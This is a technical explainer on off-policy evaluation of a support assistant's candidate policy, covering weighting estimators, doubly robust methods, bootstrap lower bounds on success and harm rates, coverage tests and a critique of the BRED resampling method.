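Any β chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, but the choice affects the variance. Setting β = 1 amounts to estimating the failure rate and subtracting it from 1. That alone would cut the inverse-propensity estimate's standard error on the assistant's log from 0.61 to 0.31 points. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that self-normalising is equivalent in large logs to setting β = V, and that the best choice is

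β* = Cov(w, w·r) / Var(w).

Suppose that in the four-action example the first action succeeds 90% of the time and the others 50%, so that V is 0.78. The best β, written β*, is then 0.97, giving a variance of 0.206/n against 0.244/n for self-normalising. For the support assistant, β* equals V, so using it gains nothing over self-normalising. Estimating β* from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, which Jeunen and Gupta remove by estimating it on separate parts of the data. Their proof is for large logs with bounded weights, and they still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small logs.

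An evaluator can sometimes get a more precise answer by estimating the candidate's advantage over the live policy directly. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) replaces the weight with the difference between the two policies' probabilities, divided by the propensity. Where the policies agree, the difference is zero and the record adds no noise. If the support assistant's candidate chose differently from the live policy in a fifth of contexts, and outcomes were about equally variable everywhere, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.18 points with a suitable β. The company would need to know what the live policy would have done in each logged context, but it could then compare the candidate with the live policy on the same customers, rather than with a figure from another period.

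### Does rejection waste the log?

Replay discards 90% of the support assistant's log, which looks like a reason to prefer weighting. But with uniform logging and a deterministic candidate, every weight is either K or 0, so

V_SN = (K × sum of accepted outcomes) / (K × number accepted),

which is replay's estimate exactly. The 180,000 discarded records have a weight of zero, so weighting ignores them too. The loss comes from poor overlap between the two policies, since nine times out of ten the assistant did something the candidate would not have done.

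When a candidate chooses at random, rejection can discard information that weighting would keep. The effective share of a weighted log is 1/E[w²], while rejection keeps 1/M. Since π₀·w = π, the average of w² over the log equals the average of w over the candidate's own choices, and an average can't exceed the maximum. So E[w²] ≤ M, and weighting always keeps at least as much information as rejection. In the four-action case, rejection keeps 36% of the log, while weighting has an effective share of 48%. In the 20-action example, the shares are 0.5% and about 1%. Chen (2005), in *Another look at rejection sampling through importance sampling*, proves a similar ranking using the chi-square distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

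By the same argument, the variance of the self-normalised estimate in a large log, E[w²(r − V)²]/n, can't exceed that of the rejection estimate, M·Var(r)/n, where Var(r) is the variance of outcomes under the candidate. With the success rates of 90% and 50%, these variances are 0.244/n and 0.480/n. The bound doesn't apply to the plain inverse-propensity estimate, whose variance in this example is 1.216/n, more than twice that of the rejection estimate.

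Rejection still has a practical advantage. The accepted records are an unweighted sample of what the candidate would do, so an evaluator can analyze them with any standard method for such samples, including methods that don't work with weights.

### Capping large weights

The inverse-propensity estimate can go badly wrong when a record's propensity is close to zero. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) notes that its variance has no upper limit in that case, and uses a clipped version, which caps each weight at some constant c:

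V_clip = (1/n) × sum of min(w, c)·r.

The variance is now at most c·V/n. For outcomes scored 0 or 1, the bias is −E[max(w − c, 0)·r], so the estimate is too low on average, by an amount that depends on how many weights exceed the cap. On the support assistant's log, every match has a weight of 10, and a cap of 5 would give an estimate of 40%. *Self normalized off policy estimators for ranking* describes the need to choose c as a practical drawback compared with self-normalising, which has nothing to tune.

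Clipping also understates the harm rate, as missing overlap does, and this matters more for a release decision. If the only harmful record in a log has a weight of 1,000 and the cap is 100, the estimate includes only a tenth of the harm. The evaluator could make the estimate overstate harm instead by capping the weights of harmless outcomes and subtracting the resulting estimate from 1. But the cap would then have to remove less than 1/10,000 of the total weight, or the estimate would exceed the harm limit even for a candidate that caused no harm.

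### Adding a model of the outcomes

The skipped records still contain contexts, and a model can predict the outcome of the candidate's action in each one. The direct method fits such a model and averages its predictions over the log. Its variance is low because it uses no weights, but any error in the model directly affects the estimate.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues tested this in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), using web searches from July 2011 in which the policy chose which type of result to put first. They fitted a model on a million records and evaluated the logging policy on its own data, so they knew the correct value. The direct method's estimates were 21% too high but had a standard deviation of only 1% across ten test sets. A bootstrap that resampled those test records would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong value. The average inverse-propensity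 estimate was within 1% of the correct value, with a standard deviation of 4%.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) × sum of [ r̂(x, π) + w·(r − r̂(x, a)) ].

Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of the logged action, and r̂(x, π) is the prediction averaged over the candidate's choices. When w is zero, the estimate uses only the prediction. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of (1 − ρ)·Δ over the candidate's choices, where Δ is the model's error and ρ is the true propensity divided by the recorded one. Suppose the true value is 80%, every true propensity is 5% higher than recorded, and the model's predictions are all 4 points too high. The direct method and the inverse-propensity estimate would each give 84%, but the doubly robust estimate would give 79.8%.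 If the recorded propensities are exact, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased whatever the model predicts, provided the evaluator fitted the model on other data.

For a deterministic candidate and exact propensities, n times the variance is

Var(μ) + E[ Var(r | x) / π₀ ] + E[ Δ²·(1 − π₀) / π₀ ],

where μ is the candidate's true success rate in each context. The first term comes from the mix of contexts, the second from chance in the outcomes, and the third from the model's errors. Suppose half the support assistant's cases are easy and half are hard, and the candidate resolves 95% and 65% of them. A perfect model would reduce the standard error from 0.28 to 0.26 points, which is like adding 29,000 records to the log. The gain is small because most of the uncertainty is chance within each type of case, and no model can predict that. A model that predicted worse than a flat 80% for everyone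 would make the estimate less precise than replay.

Results on real data are similarly modest. In the search test, the doubly robust estimate had a standard deviation of 3.9%, against 4.1% for the inverse-propensity estimate. When Dudík and colleagues estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from an uneven sample, the doubly robust method reduced the error by 13.6% on average. Jeunen and Ustimenko caution that the outcome model can be demanding to fit and may not improve the estimate. The company could fit one on its earlier training log at little risk, but doing so would hardly change the release decision.

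### Candidates that keep learning

Weighting is much less useful for a candidate that learns as it runs, because each choice depends on the history before it. The evaluator would have to weight whole histories, and if the logging policy chose uniformly among 10 actions, a matching history of 20 steps would have a weight of 10²⁰. Replay avoids this by building one history from matches anywhere in the log, though the candidate has fewer records to learn from than it would in live use.

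*Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) presents DR-ns, a method that uses more of the log than strict rejection sampling. DR-ns computes a doubly robust term for every record, including those it rejects from the history. It also accepts more records, because it multiplies each weight by a number larger than 1/M. That number is chosen so that the acceptance probability exceeds 1 in only a small share q of cases, which are always accepted. On the search data, strict rejection sampling kept about 900 of 20,000 records and DR-ns kept about 13,000, and the standard deviation of the estimates fell by half.

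The looser rule introduces bias, which can build up as early mistakes affect what the candidate learns. In a test with a text classifier that learned over 300 steps, the typical error was 0.018 for rejection sampling and 0.009 for DR-ns with q at 0.01. Raising q to 0.1 increased the DR-ns error to 0.095, almost all of it bias. Dudík and colleagues had no firm rule for choosing q, so a team certifying a release would have to keep q very small.

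The problem is harder still if actions change what happens next. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted rejection sampling to this case, accepting or rejecting either single steps or whole episodes. They tested both methods on a log of 11,550 players of an educational fractions game, with four decisions per episode. The two methods could simulate an average of 174 and 261 episodes of a learning algorithm before the data ran out.

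Running out of data can cause bias. If the logging policy took one action 99% of the time and the candidate takes it half the time, simulations that choose the rare action tend to stop early. The simulations that continue are mostly those that chose the common action, so later averages give its results too much weight. Mandel and colleagues could remove this bias by fixing M in advance for whole episodes, but that version usually accepted very few episodes.

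A company with a learning candidate could more simply release a fixed policy, with learning switched off, that picks at random among the versions the algorithm passed through in one run of DR-ns. Each version's chance of being picked depends on how much of the log it used. Dudík and colleagues prove that the same run gives an accurate estimate for this mixture, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for algorithms like the coin-flip counterexample.

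## Computing a bootstrap bound and testing its coverage

The replay estimate of the candidate's resolution rate is 80%, and the release rule requires a 95% lower bound above 79%. Since the candidate doesn't learn as it runs, we can compute that bound with the ordinary bootstrap.

### From the log to a lower bound

The evaluator

1. draws 200,000 records at random, with replacement, from the 200,000 in the log, including those that replay would reject;
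2. runs the estimator from scratch on the drawn records;
3. repeats both steps 2,000 times;
4. sorts the 2,000 estimates and takes the 100th smallest as the 95% lower bound.

For the support assistant, the resampled estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.0028, which matches the standard error from the formula. Their 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at about 0.795, so the candidate meets the requirement of 0.79. Rerunning the whole procedure would typically move the bound by about 0.0001. The computation is fast because the replay estimate depends on only three counts from the log (16,000 resolved, 4,000 unresolved and 180,000 rejected), so each resample is a single random draw of three new counts.

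Each resample must be the same size as the log, because an average over more records varies less. Resamples of 400,000 records would give a bound of about 0.797, and bounds computed that way would hold in only 88% of logs. BRED enlarges its resamples on purpose, so their spread needs a different interpretation.

With replay, an evaluator who drew bootstrap samples only from the 20,000 accepted records would get practically the same bound as one who drew from the whole log. The choice matters more for the inverse-propensity estimate, because much of its error comes from chance variation in the number of matches. Drawing only from the accepted records would fix that number at 20,000, which would cut the apparent standard error from 0.61 points to 0.28 and make the bound far too optimistic.

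If customers appear more than once, the evaluator should draw whole customers rather than single records. In the earlier example, where repeated customers made the variance 1.6 times as large, a nominal 95% bound computed by drawing single records would have only about 90% coverage. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in logs of multi-step episodes. Drawing steps one by one ignores the strong dependence within an episode, so the evaluator should draw whole episodes, although the results can vary a lot when there are few episodes.

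Running the estimator from scratch means recomputing everything the evaluator computed from the log, such as the sum of the weights or any fitted propensities. In the small-sample simulations of *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025), the most reliable bootstraps re-estimated the propensities in every resample. Their coverage was above 95% in the smallest samples and fell towards 95% as the samples grew. Some methods that kept the propensities fixed reached 95% only in the larger samples.

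### Percentile, studentised and BCa bounds

The procedure above gives the percentile bound, which works well when the estimate's distribution is roughly symmetric and has about the same spread from one log to the next. Weighted data often violate both conditions. The estimate and its standard error are both large when a log happens to contain several heavily weighted successes, and both small when it contains none.

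The studentised bootstrap allows for this by measuring each resampled estimate V* in units of its own standard error SE*. Writing V̂ for the original estimate and SE for its standard error, the evaluator computes

t* = (V* − V̂) / SE*

for every resample and sets the lower bound at

L = V̂ − t*₉₅ × SE,

where t*₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the t* values. This version helps when the standard error varies a lot between logs and the evaluator has a good formula for it. For the self-normalised estimate, the formula is √(sum of w²(r − V̂)²) / (sum of w). The method becomes erratic when only a few records carry weight, since some resamples then have a standard error close to zero and produce enormous values of t*.

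The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, needs no standard error formula. It keeps the sorted list of estimates but changes which percentile the evaluator reads. Thomas and colleagues used this version, which depends on two numbers. The first, z₀, is zero if half the resampled estimates fall below the original one, and positive if more than half do. The second, a, measures skewness: the evaluator leaves out each record in turn and checks whether the resulting changes in the estimate are lopsided. For a 95% lower bound, the evaluator computes

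z_L = z₀ − (1.645 − z₀) / (1 + a(1.645 − z₀))

and reads the percentile Φ(z_L), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If z₀ and a are both zero, this is the 5th percentile.

For 20 values from the gamma distribution in Thomas and colleagues' coverage test, z₀ and a are both typically about 0.05, so BCa uses roughly the 8th percentile as the lower bound. The 5th would be needlessly low, because the long upper tail makes ordinary lower bounds too cautious. Ordinary upper bounds also tend to be too low with such data, which is dangerous when bounding a harm rate.

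The choice of bootstrap version hardly affects the bound for the support assistant. Its outcomes are slightly skewed in the other direction, so BCa uses the 4.9th percentile, which moves the bound by less than 0.0001. An evaluator could use the percentile version here and keep BCa for smaller or more uneven logs. If the versions differ by enough to change the decision, the log is probably too small or too uneven for any of them to be reliable.

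### What justifies the bound

The bootstrap's coverage approaches 95% as the log grows, but the theory doesn't give the coverage at any particular log size. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, trace this limitation to the assumption that the resampled estimates have the same distribution as estimates from fresh logs. That assumption can be badly wrong for a small log.

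Three features of the support assistant's log make the assumption reasonable. The log has 20,000 accepted records, and an average of that many success-or-failure outcomes is very nearly normal. No weight exceeds 10, so no single record can move the estimate noticeably. Each record comes from a different customer. Under these conditions, the percentile bound should fail in about 5.1% of logs, close to the intended 5%.

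The candidate would still pass if the true standard error were twice as large, because the requirement is 3.5 standard errors below the estimate. With the same 80% resolution rate, about 4,330 accepted records would have been enough to put the bound at 0.79.

This margin covers sampling error only, not faults in the log such as wrong propensities.

### When a few records carry most of the weight

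The bootstrap can fail no matter how large the log is. In *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, Athreya (1987) studied data with infinite variance whose average, suitably scaled, has a distribution that settles into a heavy-tailed shape called a stable law. Athreya proved that the bootstrap distribution of such an average stays random instead of settling into a fixed shape, so two analysts with separate, equally enormous samples could get quite different bootstrap distributions. Knight (1989) gave a second proof in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved the converse result that even a very mild form of the bootstrap works with probability 1 only if the variance is finite.

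Importance weights can have infinite variance even if overlap holds everywhere and every propensity is exact. For a candidate that always picks the same action in a given context, the mean squared weight, E[w²], is the average of 1/π₀ over contexts, where π₀ is the propensity of the candidate's action. Suppose π₀ is below 1/100 in 10% of contexts, below 1/10,000 in 1%, and so on. The average weight is still 1, but E[w²] is infinite.

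Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that when the bootstrap distribution fails to converge in this way, a few extreme values determine its behaviour. Any record, including the largest, is absent from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears more than once in the remaining 26%. If the largest record supplies much of the total weight, the spread of the resampled estimates mostly reflects how often it was drawn. A new log would have a different largest record, perhaps a much larger one, and the resamples contain no information about it.

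A company can rule out infinite variance by giving every action a minimum probability, but this doesn't guarantee good coverage at a realistic log size. With a minimum of 1/10,000, a weight can still reach 10,000. As a simple check, the evaluator can find the record with the largest weight, calculate its share of the total weight, and recompute the bound without it. For the support assistant, the share is 1/20,000 and the bound doesn't visibly change. If removing one record changes the decision, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the bound.

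Subsampling, which recomputes the estimate on samples smaller than the log, can restore the theoretical guarantees that the ordinary bootstrap loses when the variance is infinite. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, note that subsampling gives much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap. A wider interval will often mean holding the candidate policy back, which may be the right decision with such data.

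### Outcomes that never entered the log

A bootstrap bound can also fail when the weights are modest and the variance is finite, because resampling can't produce an outcome that isn't in the log. Suppose that in 9,900 of a log's 10,000 records, the logging policy was certain to take the candidate's action. In the other 100, it took that action with probability 0.01, so the chance that none of those 100 records matches the candidate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

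Suppose the candidate's action would harm every customer in these 100 contexts and nobody elsewhere. The true harm rate is then 1%, which is 100 times the support assistant's limit. If no record matches, the estimated harm rate is zero in every resample, so the upper bound is also zero, whether we draw 2,000 resamples or a million.

If exactly one record matches, it has a weight of 100 and shows harm. Enough resamples include it three or more times to put the 95% upper bound at about 3%, well above the true value. More matches raise the bound further. The bound therefore falls below the true value only when no record matches. This happens in 37% of logs, so the nominal 95% bound has 63% coverage.

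The usual diagnostics look best when the log is least informative. Without a match, all the non-zero weights equal 1 and the effective sample size is 9,900. One match reduces it to about 5,000. The average weight without a match is 0.99, only one standard error below its expected value of 1, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. The problem is visible in the propensities of the candidate's action in each context. Over the 100 exposed contexts they add up to 1, so the log should contain only one match on average. A log three times as long would have 300 such contexts, and the chance of no match would fall to 5%.

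The success rate is also affected. If the candidate resolves 80% of the ordinary cases and none of the 100, its true rate is 79.2%. Without a match among the 100, the self-normalised estimate is centred on 80%. That error of 0.8 percentage points is nearly as large as the support assistant's whole margin.

An evaluator who finds such contexts can bound them separately. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) combines a standard interval for the well-covered part of the population with a worst-case interval for the rest. In its simulations, the standard interval's coverage fell sharply as the overlap violation grew, while the combined interval kept valid coverage. When the violation was small, the combined interval was also shorter than a worst-case interval for the whole population. In the example above, a simple version would count all 100 exposed contexts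 as failures when estimating success and as harmful when estimating harm. This would rule out release under the support assistant's harm limit, which is the right result because the log contains almost no information about 1% of customers.

### Coverage in published experiments

In Thomas and colleagues' gamma test, the BCa bound was already accurate in small samples. The bound based on Student's t distribution was too cautious in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. But the gamma distribution had a skewness of only 1.4. The support assistant's weighted outcomes, which are mostly 0 and otherwise 10, have a skewness of 3.1, and a log with rarer matches would be even more skewed. The test therefore doesn't show that 20 weighted records are enough.

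Thomas and colleagues also used the bounds to approve new policies in three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, where a policy must drive an underpowered car up a hill, fewer than 0.6% of the decisions were wrong approvals. There were none in a simple grid world or in a digital marketing simulation based on real data. These low rates are weaker evidence of coverage than they seem, because a wrong approval requires a policy that is worse than the baseline, and a search designed to find improvements may propose few of those. Thomas and colleagues called the method "semi-safe" because it relies on an assumption that is reasonable but false.

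In these tasks, the bootstrap needed less data than concentration inequalities, by about a factor of ten according to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016). It could support approving improvements after as few as 50 episodes.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the percentile bound more directly. They trained policies for Mountain Car on one part of the data, computed bounds from about 280 separate episodes, and compared the bounds with the policies' true performance in the simulator. The bounds were too high in about 5% of runs, and slightly more often in two instances. But each error rate came from only 40 runs, and two errors in 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

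The weighted bounds had good coverage but weren't useful. The weights multiplied over many steps, and the lower bound from self-normalised weighting was so far below the true value that it never showed an improvement over the logging policy. When the candidate came from a standard learning algorithm, this bound was off by 49 points of reward on average, while two methods that used fitted models were off by 6 and 8. A bound that is always very low is rarely wrong, so a coverage figure means little without the typical distance between the bound and the true value.

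Li's benchmark is closer to the support assistant's case because no decision affects another. Li computed 95% percentile intervals on two datasets with known true values, giving 2,160 intervals for each estimator. The logs had 336 records for one dataset and roughly 1,800 to 2,600 for the other. The propensities were exact, and no weight could exceed 50.

| Estimator | Logging based on the candidate's scores | Logging based on a rival's scores | Logging based on unrelated scores |
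|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Self-normalised | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Doubly robust | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Direct method | 91% | 90% | 87% |

The direct method did worst because Li's intervals left out the uncertainty from fitting the outcome model. The self-normalised intervals were wider than necessary, probably in part because Li resampled each record's finished contribution instead of recomputing the sum of the weights for each resample. On the support assistant's log, that shortcut would raise the apparent standard error from 0.28 points to 0.61.

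The table averages results over different amounts of randomness in the logging. When Li used unrelated scores and the least random logging, coverage for the inverse-propensity estimate fell to 89%, so the intervals missed the true value more than twice as often as intended. The median effective share across all datasets in those conditions was 19%. At that share, the smaller of the two logs would contain about 64 effective records and the larger about 340. With logging based on the candidate's own scores, the corresponding figures were about 190 and 1,000, and coverage was good.

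These ranges overlap, so they don't give a minimum effective sample size. The largest weight probably matters too. Its median was 4 in the favourable conditions and 50 in the unfavourable ones, and in a log of 336 records, one record with a weight of 50 supplies about 15% of the total weight. Li's intervals were also two-sided, so the results don't show how often the lower end was too high, which is the error that leads to a false release. An 11% miss rate could include mostly errors of this kind or very few of them.

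*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) found that coverage depended similarly on the weights in 2,500 simulations of policies that learned during logging. It used normal approximations with weighted estimates instead of the bootstrap. Its 95% intervals had 93% to 95% coverage when every action kept a minimum probability. For an algorithm whose exploration faded over time, which made some weights large, coverage was slightly too low in two environments and too high in a third.

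Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found much worse coverage in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*. They turned classification datasets into decision problems and bootstrapped the self-normalised estimate with exact propensities. For one family of candidates, average coverage was 52% to 55% on a dataset of 571 records and 13% to 29% on one of 28,056. Each setting used only about 10 test sets, so the individual figures are rough, but chance can't explain averages this low.

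Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the low coverage. Coverage on the large dataset was 13% even when the candidate and the logging policy had the same true value, where overlap should usually be good. A fixed error would produce low coverage in a large sample, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. Spear and colleagues flipped 10% of the rewards at random to add noise. If they calculated the true values without this noise, the estimates and the true values would measure different things. Until someone resolves this, the results are weak evidence against the bootstrap itself, though they do illustrate how a small systematic error can make a narrow interval miss the true value most of the time.

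### Testing coverage on one's own log

A published coverage rate applies to the weights and outcomes in that experiment, so an evaluator should run a similar test with the log at hand. The evaluator

1. keeps the logged contexts and propensities, assigns each context and action an assumed probability of success or harm, and computes the candidate's true value under these assumptions;
2. draws a new artificial log by sampling contexts, actions from the logging policy, and outcomes from the assumed probabilities;
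3. computes the bootstrap bound on the artificial log, exactly as for the real one;
4. repeats the last two steps 1,000 times and counts how often the bound is on the correct side of the true value.

With 1,000 repetitions, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to tell 95% from 90%. The evaluator should set the candidate's true value exactly at the requirement, so that the bound's failure rate is also the false release rate.

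The choice of assumed probabilities matters most where the log contains few matches. In the earlier example, a model fitted to the log would probably predict no harm in the 100 exposed contexts, so the test would miss the problem. The evaluator should therefore also try pessimistic assumptions, such as harm in every context where the candidate's action was rare. Under that assumption, measured coverage in the example would be about 63%.

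With 20,000 effective records and equal weights, the support assistant's resolution bound should pass such a test easily, but the harm bound should fail. If the candidate harms exactly 1 customer in 10,000, about 14% of artificial logs will contain no harmful accepted records. In those logs, the bootstrap upper bound on harm is zero, as it is for the company's real log.

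## Replaying an expanded log, and what its error measure means

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many records as the log contains. BRED, which Nicol and colleagues published in 2014, draws several times as many. They designed it for candidates that keep learning while they run, because plain replay can be very inaccurate for these. BRED also measures the uncertainty of its estimate, but for a fixed candidate like the support assistant's, that measure is far too small.

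### Too few steps to learn

If the logging policy chose uniformly among K actions, replay accepts about T/K of a log's T records, so a learning algorithm gets about T/K steps of experience instead of T. For example, van Emden and Kaptein (2018), in *contextual*, replayed the LinUCB algorithm on a log of 10,000 records with 10 actions, and about 1,000 of the records were usable. LinUCB predicts each action's reward from the context with a separate regression, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. The contexts had 100 features, so if the algorithm tried the actions about equally often, it had roughly 100 records to fit 100 coefficients for each action. With 10,000 live interactions, it would have had ten times as many records per action.

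The missing steps can make a good algorithm look worse than a simple one. Nicol and colleagues compared LinUCB with UCB, which ignores the context and so learns faster but can't tailor its choices to the user. In their simulation of 20,000 steps with 10 actions, replay would cover only the first 2,000 steps, too few for LinUCB to benefit much from its better model. They think this is probably why an algorithm much like UCB won a public challenge on Yahoo! news data, where replay determined the scores. *Data-driven evaluation of Contextual Bandit algorithms and applications to Dynamic Recommendation* (Nicol, 2014) calls the problem "time acceleration", because the world seems to change K times too fast for the algorithm.

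A longer log doesn't solve the problem, because a news article is active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls over that time. If 50,000 visits arrive while the same 20 articles are available, replay gives the algorithm about 2,500 visits to learn about them. Another day's log would cover different articles and perhaps readers with different tastes.

Splitting the log into training and test data doesn't help either. Mandel and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained on 70% of a log and tested on the rest has learned from data that another policy collected. Running live, it would have collected different data, and the evaluator also wants to know how well it collects data.

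Fixed policies don't have this problem, because their expected performance doesn't depend on how many steps they have run.

### BRED step by step

BRED restores the missing steps by making the log K times as long. The evaluator

1. draws K·T records at random, with replacement, from the T records in the log;
2. optionally adds random noise to each context, which is called jittering;
3. replays the algorithm on this expanded log, starting from an empty history, and notes the average outcome of the accepted records;
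4. repeats the first three steps B times;
5. takes the mean of the B results as the estimate, and their spread as the measure of uncertainty.

Replay accepts about one record in K, so the algorithm now gets about T steps. For the support assistant, each expanded log would have 2 million records, and replay would accept about 200,000 of them.

Jittering is meant to stop a learning algorithm from memorising repeated cases, which it could do because each original record appears K times on average. In their test of LinUCB, Nicol and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 50/√T. For a log of 10,000 records this is 0.5, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1 in the informative part of the context features. They left the automatic choice of noise level to future work. A fixed candidate can't memorise anything, so jittering only risks pairing an outcome with a context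 it didn't come from.

The expansion helps a learning algorithm because the algorithm can treat copies of the same record differently. It may reject an early copy because it would have chosen another action, then accept a later copy after learning has changed its choice. A fixed deterministic candidate always makes the same choice in the same context, so without jittering it accepts either every copy of a record or none. The support assistant's 200,000 accepted records would then be 20,000 distinct records, each repeated about ten times.

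### The theorem and its exceptions

Nicol and colleagues prove that for a policy that stays fixed over time, BRED's estimate is unbiased and the error in its uncertainty measure is of order 1/T, with high probability, once T and B are large enough. The estimate has an error of order 1/√T. With 100 times as much data, the estimate's error would shrink by a factor of 10 and the uncertainty measure's error by a factor of 100. They conclude that the fast convergence will give good control over the risk of a badly wrong estimate.

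The uncertainty measure in the theorem can be a standard error, a quantile or a confidence region. The proof assumes that logging is uniform and that both the true measure and its bootstrap version can be written as a series in powers of 1/√T. The second assumption is standard in bootstrap theory.

Nicol and colleagues note two exceptions. One is a static deterministic policy, for which the series assumption fails. They explain that such a policy wouldn't benefit from the expanded data, but they don't work out what happens to its interval. The other is an algorithm that is still learning. They say the theory doesn't hold for it because its steps aren't independent. They expect any reasonable algorithm to settle on a fixed policy eventually if the world is stable, and the theory would then apply again. They also suggest that guarantees may be possible for algorithms that behave smoothly, though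 the analysis would be much more complicated.

With these exceptions, the theorem has little practical use. It covers fixed policies that choose at random, which plain replay already evaluates without bias. It doesn't cover the learning algorithms that BRED was meant for, so Mandel and colleagues list BRED among methods that perform well in experiments but lack a guarantee of unbiasedness. It also doesn't cover the support assistant's candidate, which is static and deterministic.

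### Two tests of accuracy

Nicol and colleagues first tested BRED on artificial news data, where they could calculate the true click rate from the model that generated the data. The data had 10 articles, and each context had 15 features. Four articles had click rates between 0.4 and 0.5, whatever the context. The other six had base rates between 0.1 and 0.2 but appealed to particular readers, so an algorithm had to learn which readers should see them.

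BRED's average error in estimating LinUCB's click rate fell much faster than replay's as the log grew. Jittering made a large difference in small logs but less in larger ones. In a supplementary test with UCB, BRED again beat replay, but jittering made no difference because UCB doesn't use the context.

The second test used Yahoo! R6B, a public log of visits to the Yahoo! front page. BRED shuffles records from different times, so it needs a period of stable conditions. Nicol and colleagues therefore cut the log into about 630 windows, each with an unchanging set of articles. Longer windows would have blurred real changes, and shorter ones would have made the estimates erratic.

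They couldn't run UCB live, so they used its replay estimate on a full window as a substitute for its true click rate. In a window of 20,000 records with 20 articles, for example, replay gives UCB about 1,000 steps. They averaged UCB's click rate over 100 random reorderings of the window and treated the result as correct. They then tried to recover that click rate from a subsample of 1,000 records, on which plain replay gives UCB only about 50 steps and BRED gives it about 1,000. BRED's estimates were much closer, and replay's tended to be too low in small windows because UCB hadn't had time to reach its normal performance.

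This is good evidence that BRED reduces the bias from time acceleration. It is weaker evidence about live performance, because the click rate used as the target came from the same window as the subsample. If a window contained unusually many clicks, the estimate and the target would both tend to be too high. For both tests, Nicol and colleagues reported how far the estimates were from the target, but not coverage, which is how often BRED's intervals contained the target.

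A long simulation can also be inaccurate. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* reports a grid-world test in which three crude simulations of a learning algorithm ran for all 50 training epochs, but their root-mean-square errors against the algorithm's true learning curve were 1.15 to 1.51. A more careful simulation typically ran out of data after 16 epochs, but its error was 0.20. None of these simulations used BRED, but an evaluator who uses BRED to get a full-length run should also check the run's accuracy separately.

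### What the spread measures for a fixed policy

The calculation below, which is not in Nicol and colleagues' paper, compares BRED's spread with the actual error of its estimate when the candidate is fixed.

Let σ² be the variance of outcomes under the candidate. Each of the B replays averages about T accepted draws, so the variance of the results across replays is about

σ²/T.

This is how much the candidate's success rate would vary over T live interactions.

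The estimate's error is larger because all B replays draw on the same log. Under uniform logging, a fixed candidate accepts each record with a probability proportional to its importance weight w. The average over many replays therefore settles at the self-normalised estimate for the original log. Across fresh logs, the variance of that estimate is about

E[w²] × σ²/T.

BRED's interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of √E[w²]. For a deterministic candidate and uniform logging, E[w²] = K, so the factor is √K.

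Expanded logs resemble one another too closely to show how much a fresh log might differ, because the number of copies of each record varies too little. In an ordinary bootstrap resample, a record appears once on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. In an expanded log, it appears K times on average, with a standard deviation of about √K, so the number of copies varies only 1/√K as much relative to its average. With K = 10 actions, a given record is missing from 37% of ordinary resamples but from only about 1 in 22,000 expanded logs.

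For a deterministic candidate and a large log, the normal approximation gives the following results. The last column is the chance of releasing a candidate whose true success rate exactly equals the requirement, if the decision uses a nominal 95% lower bound and ignores the harm condition.

| Actions (K) | Interval too narrow by a factor of | Actual coverage of a two-sided 95% interval | False release rate at the requirement |
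|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 83% | 12% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 46% | 30% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 34% | 36% |

Collecting more data doesn't improve these figures, because the true error and BRED's spread both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Increasing B doesn't either, because it only makes the estimate of that spread more precise.

BRED's interval is about right if the candidate is identical to the logging policy, since every weight is then 1. For other random candidates, √E[w²] is an approximation that works best when weights and outcomes are unrelated. In the earlier four-action example, E[w²] is 2.08, so the approximation gives a factor of 1.44 and coverage of 83%. But the action the candidate chooses most often succeeds 90% of the time, so its outcomes vary less than the other actions' outcomes. Allowing for this reduces the factor to 1.19 and raises the coverage to 90%.

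None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the distribution of the candidate's average payoff over T live steps. Although the support assistant's candidate falls outside the theorem, BRED would typically estimate the spread of that distribution to within about 0.5%. Nicol and colleagues mistakenly treat this spread as the error of the estimate when they conclude that BRED gives "an extremely accurate estimation of the variability of the estimator". Earlier in the paper, they note that plain replay's estimate has the distribution of the average payoff over T/K steps. For a fixed policy, this is the correct distribution for judging the estimate's error, but BRED replaces it with the narrower one for T steps.

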